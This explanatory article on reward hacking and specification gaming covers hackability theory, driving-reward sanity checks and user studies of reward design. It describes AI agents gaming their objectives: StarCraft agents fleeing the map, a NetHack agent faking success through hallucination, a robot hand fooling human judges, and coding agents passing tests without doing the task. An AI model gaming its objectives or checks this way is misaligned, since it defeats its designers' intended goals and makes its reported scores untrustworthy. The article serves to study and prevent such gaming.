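# Interfaces that show what an AI system is optimising, so that users can inspect and correct it

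## What an optimisation target is and how it can be gamed

Many AI systems work by maximising a number. A program that learns a game adjusts its play to gain more points, a social media feed ranks posts by a figure such as the predicted chance of a click, and developers train language models on ratings of their answers by people or other models. A system's optimisation target is the score, reward or written criterion that people build, train or run it to maximise. The intended goal is what the people concerned want from the system. The two rarely match, because it is hard to write down everything people want. A proxy is a target that stands in for an intended goal without fully capturing it. Gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring higher on the optimisation target in a way that does not serve the intended goal, or that harms it.

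Researchers and companies have built interfaces that let people see the optimisation target, try it out and change it. They hope that people who use these interfaces will notice gaming and correct it. Whether people do so is an empirical question, and we need to define some terms to say what would count as an answer.

### A score that rises while the work gets worse

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the system is in some situation and takes an action, and a reward function assigns a number to that step. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run. Its return is the sum of its rewards, often with less weight on later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps late adds only 0.81. A policy is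 the rule the system uses to choose its actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each situation, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to several. Training is a search for policies with a high average return.

In an invented example, a library robot has one hour to shelve a trolley of twelve returned books. Its reward function gives 1 point each time it puts a book on the correct shelf, with no discounting. Under one policy, the robot shelves a book every five minutes, so it shelves all twelve and gets a return of 12. Under another, it shelves three books close to the trolley, then repeatedly takes one off and puts it back. Each placement takes three minutes, so the robot makes 20 placements and gets a return of 20, but nine books are still on the trolley. If the robot switches from the first policy to the second, apparent progress, the rise in the measured score, is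 two thirds. Real progress, the change in how well the robot meets the intended goal, is negative because it shelves three books instead of twelve.

The librarian can repair the rule by subtracting 1 point each time the robot takes a book off a shelf. The second policy removes books 17 times, so its return drops to 3, compared with 12 for the intended policy. But the repaired rule still doesn't penalise damage. A robot that rams all twelve books into place would outscore one that handles them carefully but shelves only ten before time runs out.

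### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Could a designer leave things out of a target and still have one that no system can game? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. They compare two reward functions, the proxy and a "true" one that stands for the intended goal as if someone had managed to write it out. Let J₁(π) be the average return of a policy π under the first function and J₂(π) its average return under the second. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

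J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If the set contains no two such policies, the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return, though it may leave it unchanged. The library robot's first rule is hackable because the second policy scores 20 on the proxy to the first policy's 12, but shelves 3 books to the first policy's 12.

Some omissions from a proxy reward look harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is whether to clean each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which are truly worth 2 points together.

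Even the harmless omission can make the proxy rank policies wrongly once policies can be random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing otherwise, so it averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true function. Another cleans the kitchen every day and scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true function. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although the second is better.

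This is the general rule. According to the paper's abstract, two reward functions can be unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The full theorem also allows a pair that ranks all policies in exactly the same order. Neither case is much use to a designer, because a system can learn nothing from a constant proxy, and a proxy that ranks every policy as the true reward does simplifies nothing that matters.

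The reason is geometrical. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later visits discounted. Its average return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts along which the return rises. Stochastic policies fill a region with volume in this space, so small steps are possible in every direction from a point inside it. Unless the two reward functions point the same way, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper mainly about learned simulators, arrives at the same theorem by comparing the slopes of the two return functions at each policy. The theorem also applies to the set of policies that come close to the best return and to the set of nearly deterministic policies, because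 both sets still have volume.

Even a careful reading of a target therefore cannot show that it is safe to maximise without limit. Outside the two useless cases, the proxy always puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. The practical risk is that training will lead from the better policy to the worse one. Whether it does depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and how long it runs, so people have to test the target against actual behaviour. Similarly, for learned rewards, Skalse and colleagues recommend training the policy in a safe and controlled setting and validating it before deployment.

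The result does not extend to finite sets of policies, where every reward function has at least one unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. These sets include the set of all deterministic policies when there are finitely many situations and actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original proof used without stating, which is that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one line. A designer cannot tell from the existence of an unhackable proxy whether her own proxy is unhackable.

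The theorem also doesn't cover limited optimisation. It concerns whether a bad pair of policies exists, but a real training run may never find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to produce hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and others, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and saw hacking in five. The definition also counts any behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return as a fault, though most such behaviour is not dangerous. For example, solving climate change would earn a dishwashing robot a low proxy return and a high true return, but the robot will not discover how to do it while learning to wash dishes.

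*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from that objection. It requires only that a proxy correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy visits, and it defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true return below that of the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do, but optimising speed alone breaks the correlation. The paper proves that a suitable penalty for straying from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true return, and that a weaker correlation requires a larger penalty. This is probably the better account of how engineers choose proxies, but outside an experiment, nobody has written down the true reward, so someone still has to judge behaviour.

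### Two cases where the number looked right

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved. One concerns a 2019 benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which each learning agent controls one unit in a small battle. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that rewards were going up and the team thought training was on course. When they looked at what the agents were doing, they found that the agents ran out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. The game's own scripted opponent program, which is fairly competent, then took over and did the fighting. The researchers changed the boundary so that this no longer worked.

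In the second case, from 2024, Klissarov and others trained an agent on the dungeon game NetHack, using a reward model derived from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, somewhere on levels four to nine. The environment's check recorded a success in 40% of attempts, an unprecedented rate, but the trajectories showed that the agent had stayed on the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes every monster change its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, and the check counted this as a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole. The researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored better, which means that a stronger system can game a target that a weaker one did not.

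Two anecdotes can't show how often targets are gamed, and neither involves a current system. Still, mathematicians have since reported programs that exploit flaws in the code meant to score them, and coding agents have passed software tests without doing the task. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a newly designed objective should not be trusted even after extensive experiments.

### Visible, testable, revisable

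The StarCraft researchers could read and change their target, but they had no test of it until they watched the agents. An interface may let users read, change or test a target without letting them do the other two, so the three are worth distinguishing.

A target is visible when the people concerned can read it or an accurate account of it. It is testable when they can find out how it scores particular behaviour, preferably behaviour they choose, and compare that score with their own judgement. It is revisable when they can change it and the system then runs on the changed version. For example, a librarian who reads the target "one point for each book shelved" may see nothing wrong with it. If she can enter an hour of reshelving the same three books and get back a score of 20, she can see that the target rewards pointless work. She can correct this only if she can also change the target.

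People can test an optimisation target without being able to read it. A learned reward model is a neural network whose weights mean almost nothing to a reader, but anyone with access can submit examples and look at the scores. However, a test can mislead people if it shows them too little of the system's behaviour. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues also include, people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, and the judges mistook this for a grasp. The researchers then added visual cues to help people judge depth.

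*SPEAR*, a position paper on AI agents (Long and Chilton, 2026), similarly argues that visibility helps when users can compare outcomes with their intentions and respond to a mismatch, and that exposing more information is not enough. A travel agent program that reports "Your flight is confirmed" gives the user nothing to compare. If it instead reports that the flight costs $350 and lands 30 minutes after her deadline, next to a button for finding an earlier one, she can see the mismatch and respond to it.

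### Specification, process and evaluation

Visibility, testability and revisability describe how an interface presents a target. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) divides the whole exchange between a user and an AI system into parts. Its starting point is that users of older software choose operations, such as deleting a word, while users of recent AI describe an outcome and leave the operations to the system. This creates three places where the user and the system can be misaligned.

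Specification alignment means that the user and the AI system agree on what to do. The user states an outcome, checks how the system has interpreted it and refines the interpretation. For example, a coding assistant asked to "write a TODO app" might first reply that it will write one in JavaScript and HTML that lets users add and delete items. Process alignment means that they agree on how to do it, including which libraries and coding style to use, so users may want to observe and audit the work. Evaluation alignment means that the system helps the user assess the result. Terry and colleagues distinguish two levels of this help. The first helps users verify that the output meets their objective. The second, which is much harder to provide, helps them understand the output.

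Gaming can occur at each of these points. The library robot's first rule was a faulty specification. Anyone who watched the StarCraft agents' process could see the gaming. In NetHack, the evaluation failed because the success check could not tell a hallucinated Oracle from a real one. An agent can also reach the right outcome through an unacceptable process. Long and Chilton describe an agent that books the right flight but charges the user's personal card without asking, after finding that the company account has expired. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that a model still fails on evaluation if it gives correct answers that users cannot verify.

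Terry and colleagues' framework is conceptual. They apply it to existing image and coding tools, ran no user study of their own and explicitly leave specification gaming outside their scope. Designers can use the framework to decide where to look for problems, but there is no evidence in the paper that users who look will find them. Long and Chilton keep the three parts and add two that concern longer use: what an agent carries over from past interactions, and how people adjust their trust. Changes in trust are directly relevant to gaming. One of their imagined users, after several successful bookings, reads only the summary and no longer checks the full itinerary.

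### What would show that an interface catches gaming

A study can show that an interface helps people detect gaming only if some of the cases participants review were gamed and the researchers know which. The researchers then have to measure the share of gamed cases that participants found and count the sound cases they flagged by mistake. They also need a comparison group that did the same task without the interface.

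Suppose there are 100 runs, of which 10 are gamed. A participant who flags every run finds all ten but raises 90 false alarms, so the share of gamed runs found has to be judged alongside the false alarms. Now suppose that people with the interface find eight of the ten and wrongly flag nine of the other 90, while a group without the interface finds seven and also wrongly flags nine. The interface then accounts for only one of the eight gamed runs found, which would not be clear without the comparison group.

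Many studies of these interfaces measure outcomes other than gaming, such as users' understanding or workload, and their results are easy to mistake for evidence about gaming. Terry and colleagues cite a user study by Liu and others of a system that turns generated spreadsheet code into editable pseudocode, which participants found useful for understanding the code and for debugging. But a person can fully understand the objective "one point for each book shelved" without realising that a robot could earn points by shelving the same book repeatedly. Lower workload is ambiguous, because it may mean that users checked less.

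Higher final performance needs the most care to interpret. Gaming will raise performance if it is measured by the optimisation target itself. A rise in an independent measure of the intended goal is real progress, but it may come from a better first draft of the target, without anyone having noticed a gamed run.

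## Eight sanity checks applied to driving rewards

Simple arithmetic can expose some faults in an optimisation target before anyone trains a system on it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, set out eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to published research on cars that learn to drive by reinforcement learning. They reviewed 19 publications and picked ten for closer study, trying to reconstruct each one's whole reward function, mostly by writing to the researchers who had designed it.

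| Check | Question | Information needed | Failures in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Does the reward include hints about how to behave, with no guarantee that they are harmless? | Every reward term and the reason for it | 13 of 19 included hints; of these, none of the 8 studied closely offered a guarantee |
| 2. Mismatched preferences | When people agree that one trajectory is better, does it get the higher return? | Two trajectories, their returns and people's judgement | 7 of 9 |
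| 3. Undesired risk tolerance | At what level of risk does acting score the same as not acting, and would people accept that risk? | Three returns and a human benchmark | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Does the reward encourage bad behaviour seen in trained policies? | Recordings of trained policies | One mild case, no full count |
| 5. Missing attributes | Does the reward ignore an outcome that people care about? | A list of the outcomes that matter | 10 of 10 |
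| 6. Redundant attributes | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | The definition of each term | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Did the designers tune the reward until a trained system did well? | The history of the design | 8 of 8 |
| 8. Incomplete description | Does the publication omit the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a run? | The full specification | 9 of 10 |

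A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. In an earlier version of the paper, Knox and colleagues (2021) also treated a missing attribute as a warning. The totals differ because collisions appeared impossible in one of the ten driving tasks, and because the researchers behind eight publications described how they designed their rewards.

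### A crash that outscores a parked car

People struggle to give a drive a consistent score, but they can often say immediately which of two drives is better. For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed everyone would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that crashed a higher return, although one of the seven was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world safety standards.

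One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of added speed, and it subtracts 2 points if the car moves fully into the other lane. According to Knox and colleagues, total collision damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car regains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, leaves its lane and crashes at the halfway point gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501 points, while the parked car gets 0.

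A car trained on this function would not necessarily seek out crashes, because a completed trip earns 1,003 points and a car that can drive safely does best by arriving. The fault matters when the car can't drive safely, because staying parked still scores worst, even below crashing.

In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls this comparison the most powerful method he is aware of for finding a misaligned reward. He also shows how a bad reward can pass it. Suppose a successful trip returns 10, parking returns 0 and a crash returns −50. These returns rank the outcomes correctly, but a policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than the return for parking.

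### The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same

The third check finds the point where that switch happens. Knox and colleagues work it out for a reward function that Isele and others published in 2018 for a car crossing an intersection. The function gives −0.01 for each time step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume a left turn of about 20 metres that takes four seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds and no discounting. The three returns are then:

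- successful crossing: 20 × (−0.01) + 1 = 0.8
- not driving: 100 × (−0.01) = −1
- crash halfway: 10 × (−0.01) − 10 = −10.1

Let q be the probability of a crash. Driving and not driving have the same average return when

−1 = (1 − q) × 0.8 + q × (−10.1),

which gives q = 1.8 / 10.9, or about 0.165. This is the indifference point. A car that crashes on slightly fewer than one trip in six still scores better than a car that never sets off.

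Knox and colleagues convert this into kilometres per collision to compare it with human driving. The indifference point corresponds to (1 − q)/q, or about 5.06, successful crossings for each crash, and the crashed trip covers half the route. That makes 5.56 route lengths of 0.02 km each, or 0.11 km per collision.

The human benchmark starts from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which gives police-reported crashes per mile driven in the United States in 2014 and 2015. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had the highest rate. Knox and colleagues multiplied that rate by 37, an estimate of how much being over the alcohol limit raises the risk. None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than this hypothetical drunk teenager's. The most cautious, from a system called LeTS-Drive, has its indifference point at 1.02 km per collision, which the authors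 put at 2,000 times the teenager's crash rate. (The crash return printed for LeTS-Drive, −515.71, leaves out the car's speed, but the full formula does give 1.02 km.)

By these figures, the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision, so the intersection reward allows about 18,000 times as many collisions per kilometre. To match even the teenager's rate, the designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000 if they changed nothing else. The comparison is rough, since police reports miss minor collisions and the human figures average over all kinds of road, while this car is always at an intersection, but neither difference seems likely to explain a gap this large.

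The result also depends on settings outside the reward formula. Isele and others used a 60-second limit for intersections where something blocks the car's view, so the penalty for not driving is 3 points there instead of 1. With the other assumptions unchanged, the indifference point rises to a crash on 35% of trips. The same weights therefore allow more risk where the car can see less.

One objection to the third check is that a heavy collision penalty can stop a car from learning. At first the car crashes often, so it may correctly conclude that it should never move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Designers should also check whether the training software clips large rewards and penalties, which Knox's slides list as a trap. The slides give the example of −1,000,000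 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the software limits every reward to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

### Hints, gaps and tuning

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide a learner towards good behaviour, usually because the real reward comes too rarely to learn from. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Thirteen of the 19 driving rewards broke this rule, for example by rewarding cars for passing others or keeping to the centre of the lane. Shaping can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

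Some forms of shaping are provably safe under certain assumptions. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each situation a value and rewards only changes in that value. The library robot's repaired rule had the same structure, because the robot lost the point for shelving a book when it took the book off the shelf again. None of the eight closely studied publications that used shaping separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe.

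The fourth check is the most direct test for gaming, and it requires a trained policy. A designer who sees suspicious behaviour calculates the trajectory's return, then changes the trajectory just enough to remove the behaviour and recalculates. If the original scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving research. Their one example is the racing game, where the reward favoured the centre of the track and the cars did not take the best racing line.

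Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had already removed the worst cases. In the seventh check they warn against this practice, in which designers train a system, watch it and adjust the reward until they like the result. The reward may suit only one learning algorithm and one length of training. In his slides, Knox reports a later experiment in which rewards did overfit in this way. Knox and colleagues accept tuning when it changes a separate shaping reward, or when the behaviour has taught the designers something about what they want.

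The first three checks can't replace the fourth because, according to Dharna and colleagues, loopholes arise from how an objective interacts with the environment, the agent's observations and the agent's available actions.

For the fifth check, Knox and colleagues listed eight attributes that a driving reward should cover: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. All ten rewards missed at least one, though the researchers call this exercise highly subjective. Including an attribute also doesn't settle how to measure it. If a reward counts the share of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues prefer the second.

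Redundant attributes cause the opposite problem. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the reward counts damage to the car twice.

### The authors were the only users

Knox and colleagues ran the checks themselves and showed that experts who know the checks can find flaws in published reward functions. Their study had no participants, so it doesn't show whether other designers would find more flaws with the checks than without them. They also didn't measure how well anyone detects gaming, because they mostly analysed formulas and not the behaviour of trained cars.

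The rate of false alarms is unknown too, because the survey included no reward function shown to be sound. Every testable function failed the third and fifth checks, so a pass or fail on those checks wouldn't help a designer choose between the rewards. The size of the failure might help, since LeTS-Drive's 1.02 km per collision is still nine times better than 0.11.

A later study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), did involve users. It gave 11 practitioners an alignment score to help them choose between reward functions. The score builds on the idea behind the second check, but the study didn't test the eight checks.

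### Building a reward from stated objectives

The eight checks look for faults in a finished reward function. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (August 2026), Shi and Knox try to prevent three of those faults: redundant terms, gaming and a mismatch with people's preferences. Their procedure, intended for non-experts, turns a plain-language description of a task into a weighted sum of measured outcomes.

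The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", for example, both come down to saving time. She then chooses something measurable for each basic objective, such as trip duration in seconds or, for collisions, peak acceleration. Shi and Knox expect this to reduce gaming because the terms come from what people want rather than from hints about behaviour. But the measures are still proxies, and an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian also has a high peak acceleration. If a system could game one proxy, Shi and Knox suggest using several, so that it can satisfy them all only by behaving roughly as intended.

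Next, the designer removes redundant measures using a diagram of causes. Suppose that harsh braking and swerving are the only causes of passenger discomfort in the diagram. If it costs 1 to measure each of them and 5 to survey passengers, she can measure both causes for 2 and drop the survey. More generally, her measures must block every path in the diagram from a root cause to an outcome she wants to cover. Shi and Knox prove that finding the cheapest such set is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently.

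This step can bring back problems the eight checks are supposed to catch. A reward for gentle braking specifies how the car should drive, which is close to shaping. The reward also omits any cause the designer left out of the diagram. Knox and colleagues' earlier paper describes passengers who are frightened when a driver brakes safely but later than they would like, which a measure of harsh braking could miss.

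Finally, the designer sets the weights by answering questions about pairs of invented trips. If x_A and x_B are the lists of measurements for two trips and w is the list of weights, preferring trip A means that

w · (x_A − x_B) ≥ 0.

Each answer rules out some of the remaining weights, and the program chooses pairs that will rule out a large share. For example, someone who would pay $5 more to arrive ten minutes earlier values a minute at 50 cents or more. The program might next ask whether they would pay a dollar a minute.

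Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never contradict each other. The program only asks questions that earlier answers leave open, so the answers' consistency doesn't show that they are right. If someone makes a mistake, the program discards the correct weights and no later answer can reveal the error.

Proofs support the framework's second step and known mathematical guarantees support its third, but Shi and Knox report no experiment. They did not train a system on a reward produced this way or ask anyone to try the procedure. It is still unknown whether the framework prevents gaming or helps non-experts.

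### What a user would need to see

An interface for the eight checks would have to show every reward term with its weight and unit, the discount factor, the length of a time step, the conditions that end a run and any clipping. It would also have to let users enter or edit a trajectory and see its return broken down by term. For the CARLA crash, the user would see +500 for distance next to −0.00002 for damage.

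For the risk check, the user could enter a successful trip, a failed trip and a safe default, and the interface could calculate the indifference point. It should recalculate when the user changes a weight or the time limit, and show the result in a familiar unit such as kilometres per collision. The user would still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable and list the outcomes she cares about. The interface could show that list beside the reward terms so that she can see gaps and overlaps.

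The remaining checks need information from training. Knox recommends plotting the true return and the shaped return separately. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the system is collecting rewards for hints while doing worse at the task. The plot can't reveal a fault in the true reward, however. To look for loopholes, the user needs recordings of trained behaviour and a way to cut out a suspicious stretch. Cutting the reshelving from the library robot's run, for example, would lower its return from 20 to 3. The interface should also log each change to the reward, the behaviour that prompted it and the learning algorithm in use at the time.

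## Experts choosing a reward, with and without an alignment score

Knox and colleagues studied published reward functions for driving, so they did not observe anyone designing one. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning design a reward function from scratch. The participants came from four US research universities, and more than half were PhD students. Each spent an hour on a task small enough for a computer to work out the best possible behaviour, so the researchers could check every reward against a correct answer.

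### Four numbers for a hungry agent

The Hungry Thirsty task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls between some of the squares. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food, and only when the agent isn't thirsty. The agent counts as fed only if it ate on the previous step. Thirst arrives at random, with a probability of 0.1 per step, and goes away only when the agent drinks at the water. The intended goal is to be fed on as many steps as possible, so a good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

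Participants wrote a reward function of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents before submitting their best reward function, algorithm and settings. All of them could have used a reward function that matches the goal exactly, giving 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants added the kind of hints that Knox and colleagues warn against.

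To test a submitted reward, Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under it and the best policy under the exact reward. They called the submitted reward valid if both policies kept the agent fed equally well. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) were valid. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 (47%) were. The walk between opposite corners took 16 steps on the 6 × 6 grid that the first 12 participants used. After seeing those participants struggle, Booth and colleagues shrank the grid to 4 × 4, which cut the walk to nine steps.

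The layout changed at random whenever a participant trained a new agent. Four of the 12 possible layouts put food and water in opposite corners, so someone who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing one of those four. A reward could therefore look fine in every run its designer watched and still fail in other layouts.

### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

Participants spoke aloud as they worked, and Booth and colleagues sorted their comments into themes. Most participants (83%) set the numbers by rating how good it is to be in each state. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate, although a learning algorithm maximises the accumulated total.

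One participant, P25, said that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The table compares P25's reward with the exact reward and with that of another participant, P23.

| State | Exact reward | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
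| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

P25's numbers fail as an optimisation target, although they look reasonable as opinions about single moments. The best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, which games the reward because the agent keeps collecting it without ever eating.

Some rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose that food and water are nine steps apart. An agent at the food eats for about ten steps, on average, before it gets thirsty, and earns 1.0 on each. It then walks nine steps to the water, hungry and thirsty, at −1.0 a step, and nine steps back, hungry but no longer thirsty, at 0.3 a step. Its average reward is

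(10 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 + 9 × 0.3) / 28 ≈ 0.13 per step.

An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on every step when it isn't thirsty. Even if it is thirsty on one step in ten, it averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.17. This estimate ignores discounting. It also favours the agent that walks, because the chance of covering nine steps without getting thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or 39%, and an agent that gets thirsty on the way has to turn back.

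The same rough count explains why a reward can be valid in one layout and not in another. Under P23's reward, an agent that walks three steps between food and water averages about 0.71, well above the 0.5 it could earn by staying at the water. At nine steps the average falls to 0.50, and thirst on the way lowers it further. Booth and colleagues found this reward valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners and invalid when they were in opposite ones. P23 was one of the few participants who saw the danger, and said that an agent might "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but P23's reward still gives 0.5 for being at the water while hungry.

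These participants could read their reward, test it by training agents and revise it as often as they liked within the hour. Sixteen of the 30 still submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout. The study had no comparison group, and Booth and colleagues counted faulty rewards but did not count the agents that participants noticed gaming a reward during the session. Some participants may therefore have caught and fixed a gamed reward before submitting. Half of the participants named a specific mistake at least once before changing the numbers in their reward.

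### A reward that suits one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also asked whether trial and error produces rewards that work only in the conditions where the designer tried them. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it outperforms some alternative with the designer's algorithm and settings but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of both.

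They began with a computer experiment on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They trained ten agents on each, counted the fed steps throughout training and ranked the rewards by this count, then changed one setting and ranked them again. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. Changing the algorithm on a smaller set of 107 rewards that participants had written gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

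A reward that worked well with one algorithm could be useless with another. One that participants had tried, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0], averaged 232,055 fed steps over training with one standard algorithm (DDQN) and 107 with another (A2C). The count covers all of training, so a reward that agents learn from slowly scores low even if they end up behaving well. The experiment therefore shows that a reward's usefulness for learning depends heavily on the algorithm, but not that agents gamed the rewards that did badly.

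To look for overfitting among the participants, Booth and colleagues studied the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. They used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward each person had tried. They counted a reward as clearly better if it produced 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 runs, or four more per 200-step run. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had discarded a reward that was clearly better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. Participant P20, for example, discarded a reward that averaged 138,092 fed steps with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031.

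The 68% figure probably overstates the harm. Participants tried about four rewards each, so a typical participant discarded three. Each discarded reward was tested with three algorithms, and a single win in those nine tests was enough to count as overfitting. Participants were also competing for a bonus with an algorithm they chose themselves, so it was sensible to submit a reward tuned to that algorithm, but the test did not account for their choice. The tuning becomes a problem when somebody later changes the algorithm or uses the same reward to compare two algorithms.

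Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the problem and once as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. An interface with a single box for the reward doesn't let a designer enter the two versions separately.

### Scoring a reward by how it ranks trajectories

Booth and colleagues could call a reward valid or invalid because they knew the exact one. For tasks where nobody does, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* turns a person's judgement of behaviour into a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or alignment score. A person compares trajectories in pairs, or ranks a whole set. A program calculates each trajectory's return under the proposed reward and discount factor, and counts how often the two orderings agree. The score is

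(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs that are tied only in the person's judgement. Statisticians call this formula Kendall's tau-b. It gives 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

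The paper's worked example uses the driving reward from Knox's slides, under which a policy that crashes on one trip in ten outscores a parked car. The reward ranks four options in the order successful trip, risky policy, parked car, crash. A sensible person would put the parked car above the risky policy. Four options make six pairs, of which five agree and one disagrees:

(5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) ≈ 0.67.

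Ties lower the score less than reversals do. If the reward had given the parked car and the risky policy the same return, the score would have been 5 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

When there are no ties, the share of pairs that agree is (1 + score) / 2, so a score of 0.67 means that 83% of pairs agree. The one pair this reward gets wrong decides whether a dangerous car should be on the road. The formula gives every pair the same weight, so swapping two equally safe trips, one slightly slower than the other, would lower the score just as much. A user can tell from the score that something is wrong, but she has to look at the pairs themselves to see how much it matters.

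Some changes to a reward leave the score alone, and they should, because they don't affect which behaviour is better. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one such change. Potential-based shaping is another, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation, or from the same distribution of situations. If Φ(s) is the value the designer gives to situation s, each step adds the discounted value of the new situation minus the value of the old one. Over an endless run, all the values cancel except the first:

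shaped return = original return − Φ(starting situation).

Two trajectories that start in the same place lose the same amount, so their order stays the same. If they start in different places, there is always some Φ that reverses their order. The score would then fall because of a harmless hint, or fail to reflect a fault.

The proofs cover runs that never end. In such runs, adding the same constant to the reward at every step also leaves the score unchanged, because every return rises by the same amount. But in tasks such as driving, where a crash ends the run early, an extra point per step favours longer runs and can change the ranking.

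### The trajectories decide what the score can detect

The score covers only the trajectories in the set, so it can reveal a loophole only if one of them exploits it. The library robot's first reward, for example, gives a point for every book placed. Suppose the librarian ranks three runs without reshelving, in which the robot shelves 12, 10 and 7 books, in that order. Her ranking matches the returns, so the score is 1. She then adds the reshelving run, which has a return of 20, and ranks it last. Her ranking now agrees with the returns on three pairs of runs and disagrees on the other three, so the score drops to 0, even though the reward hasn't changed.

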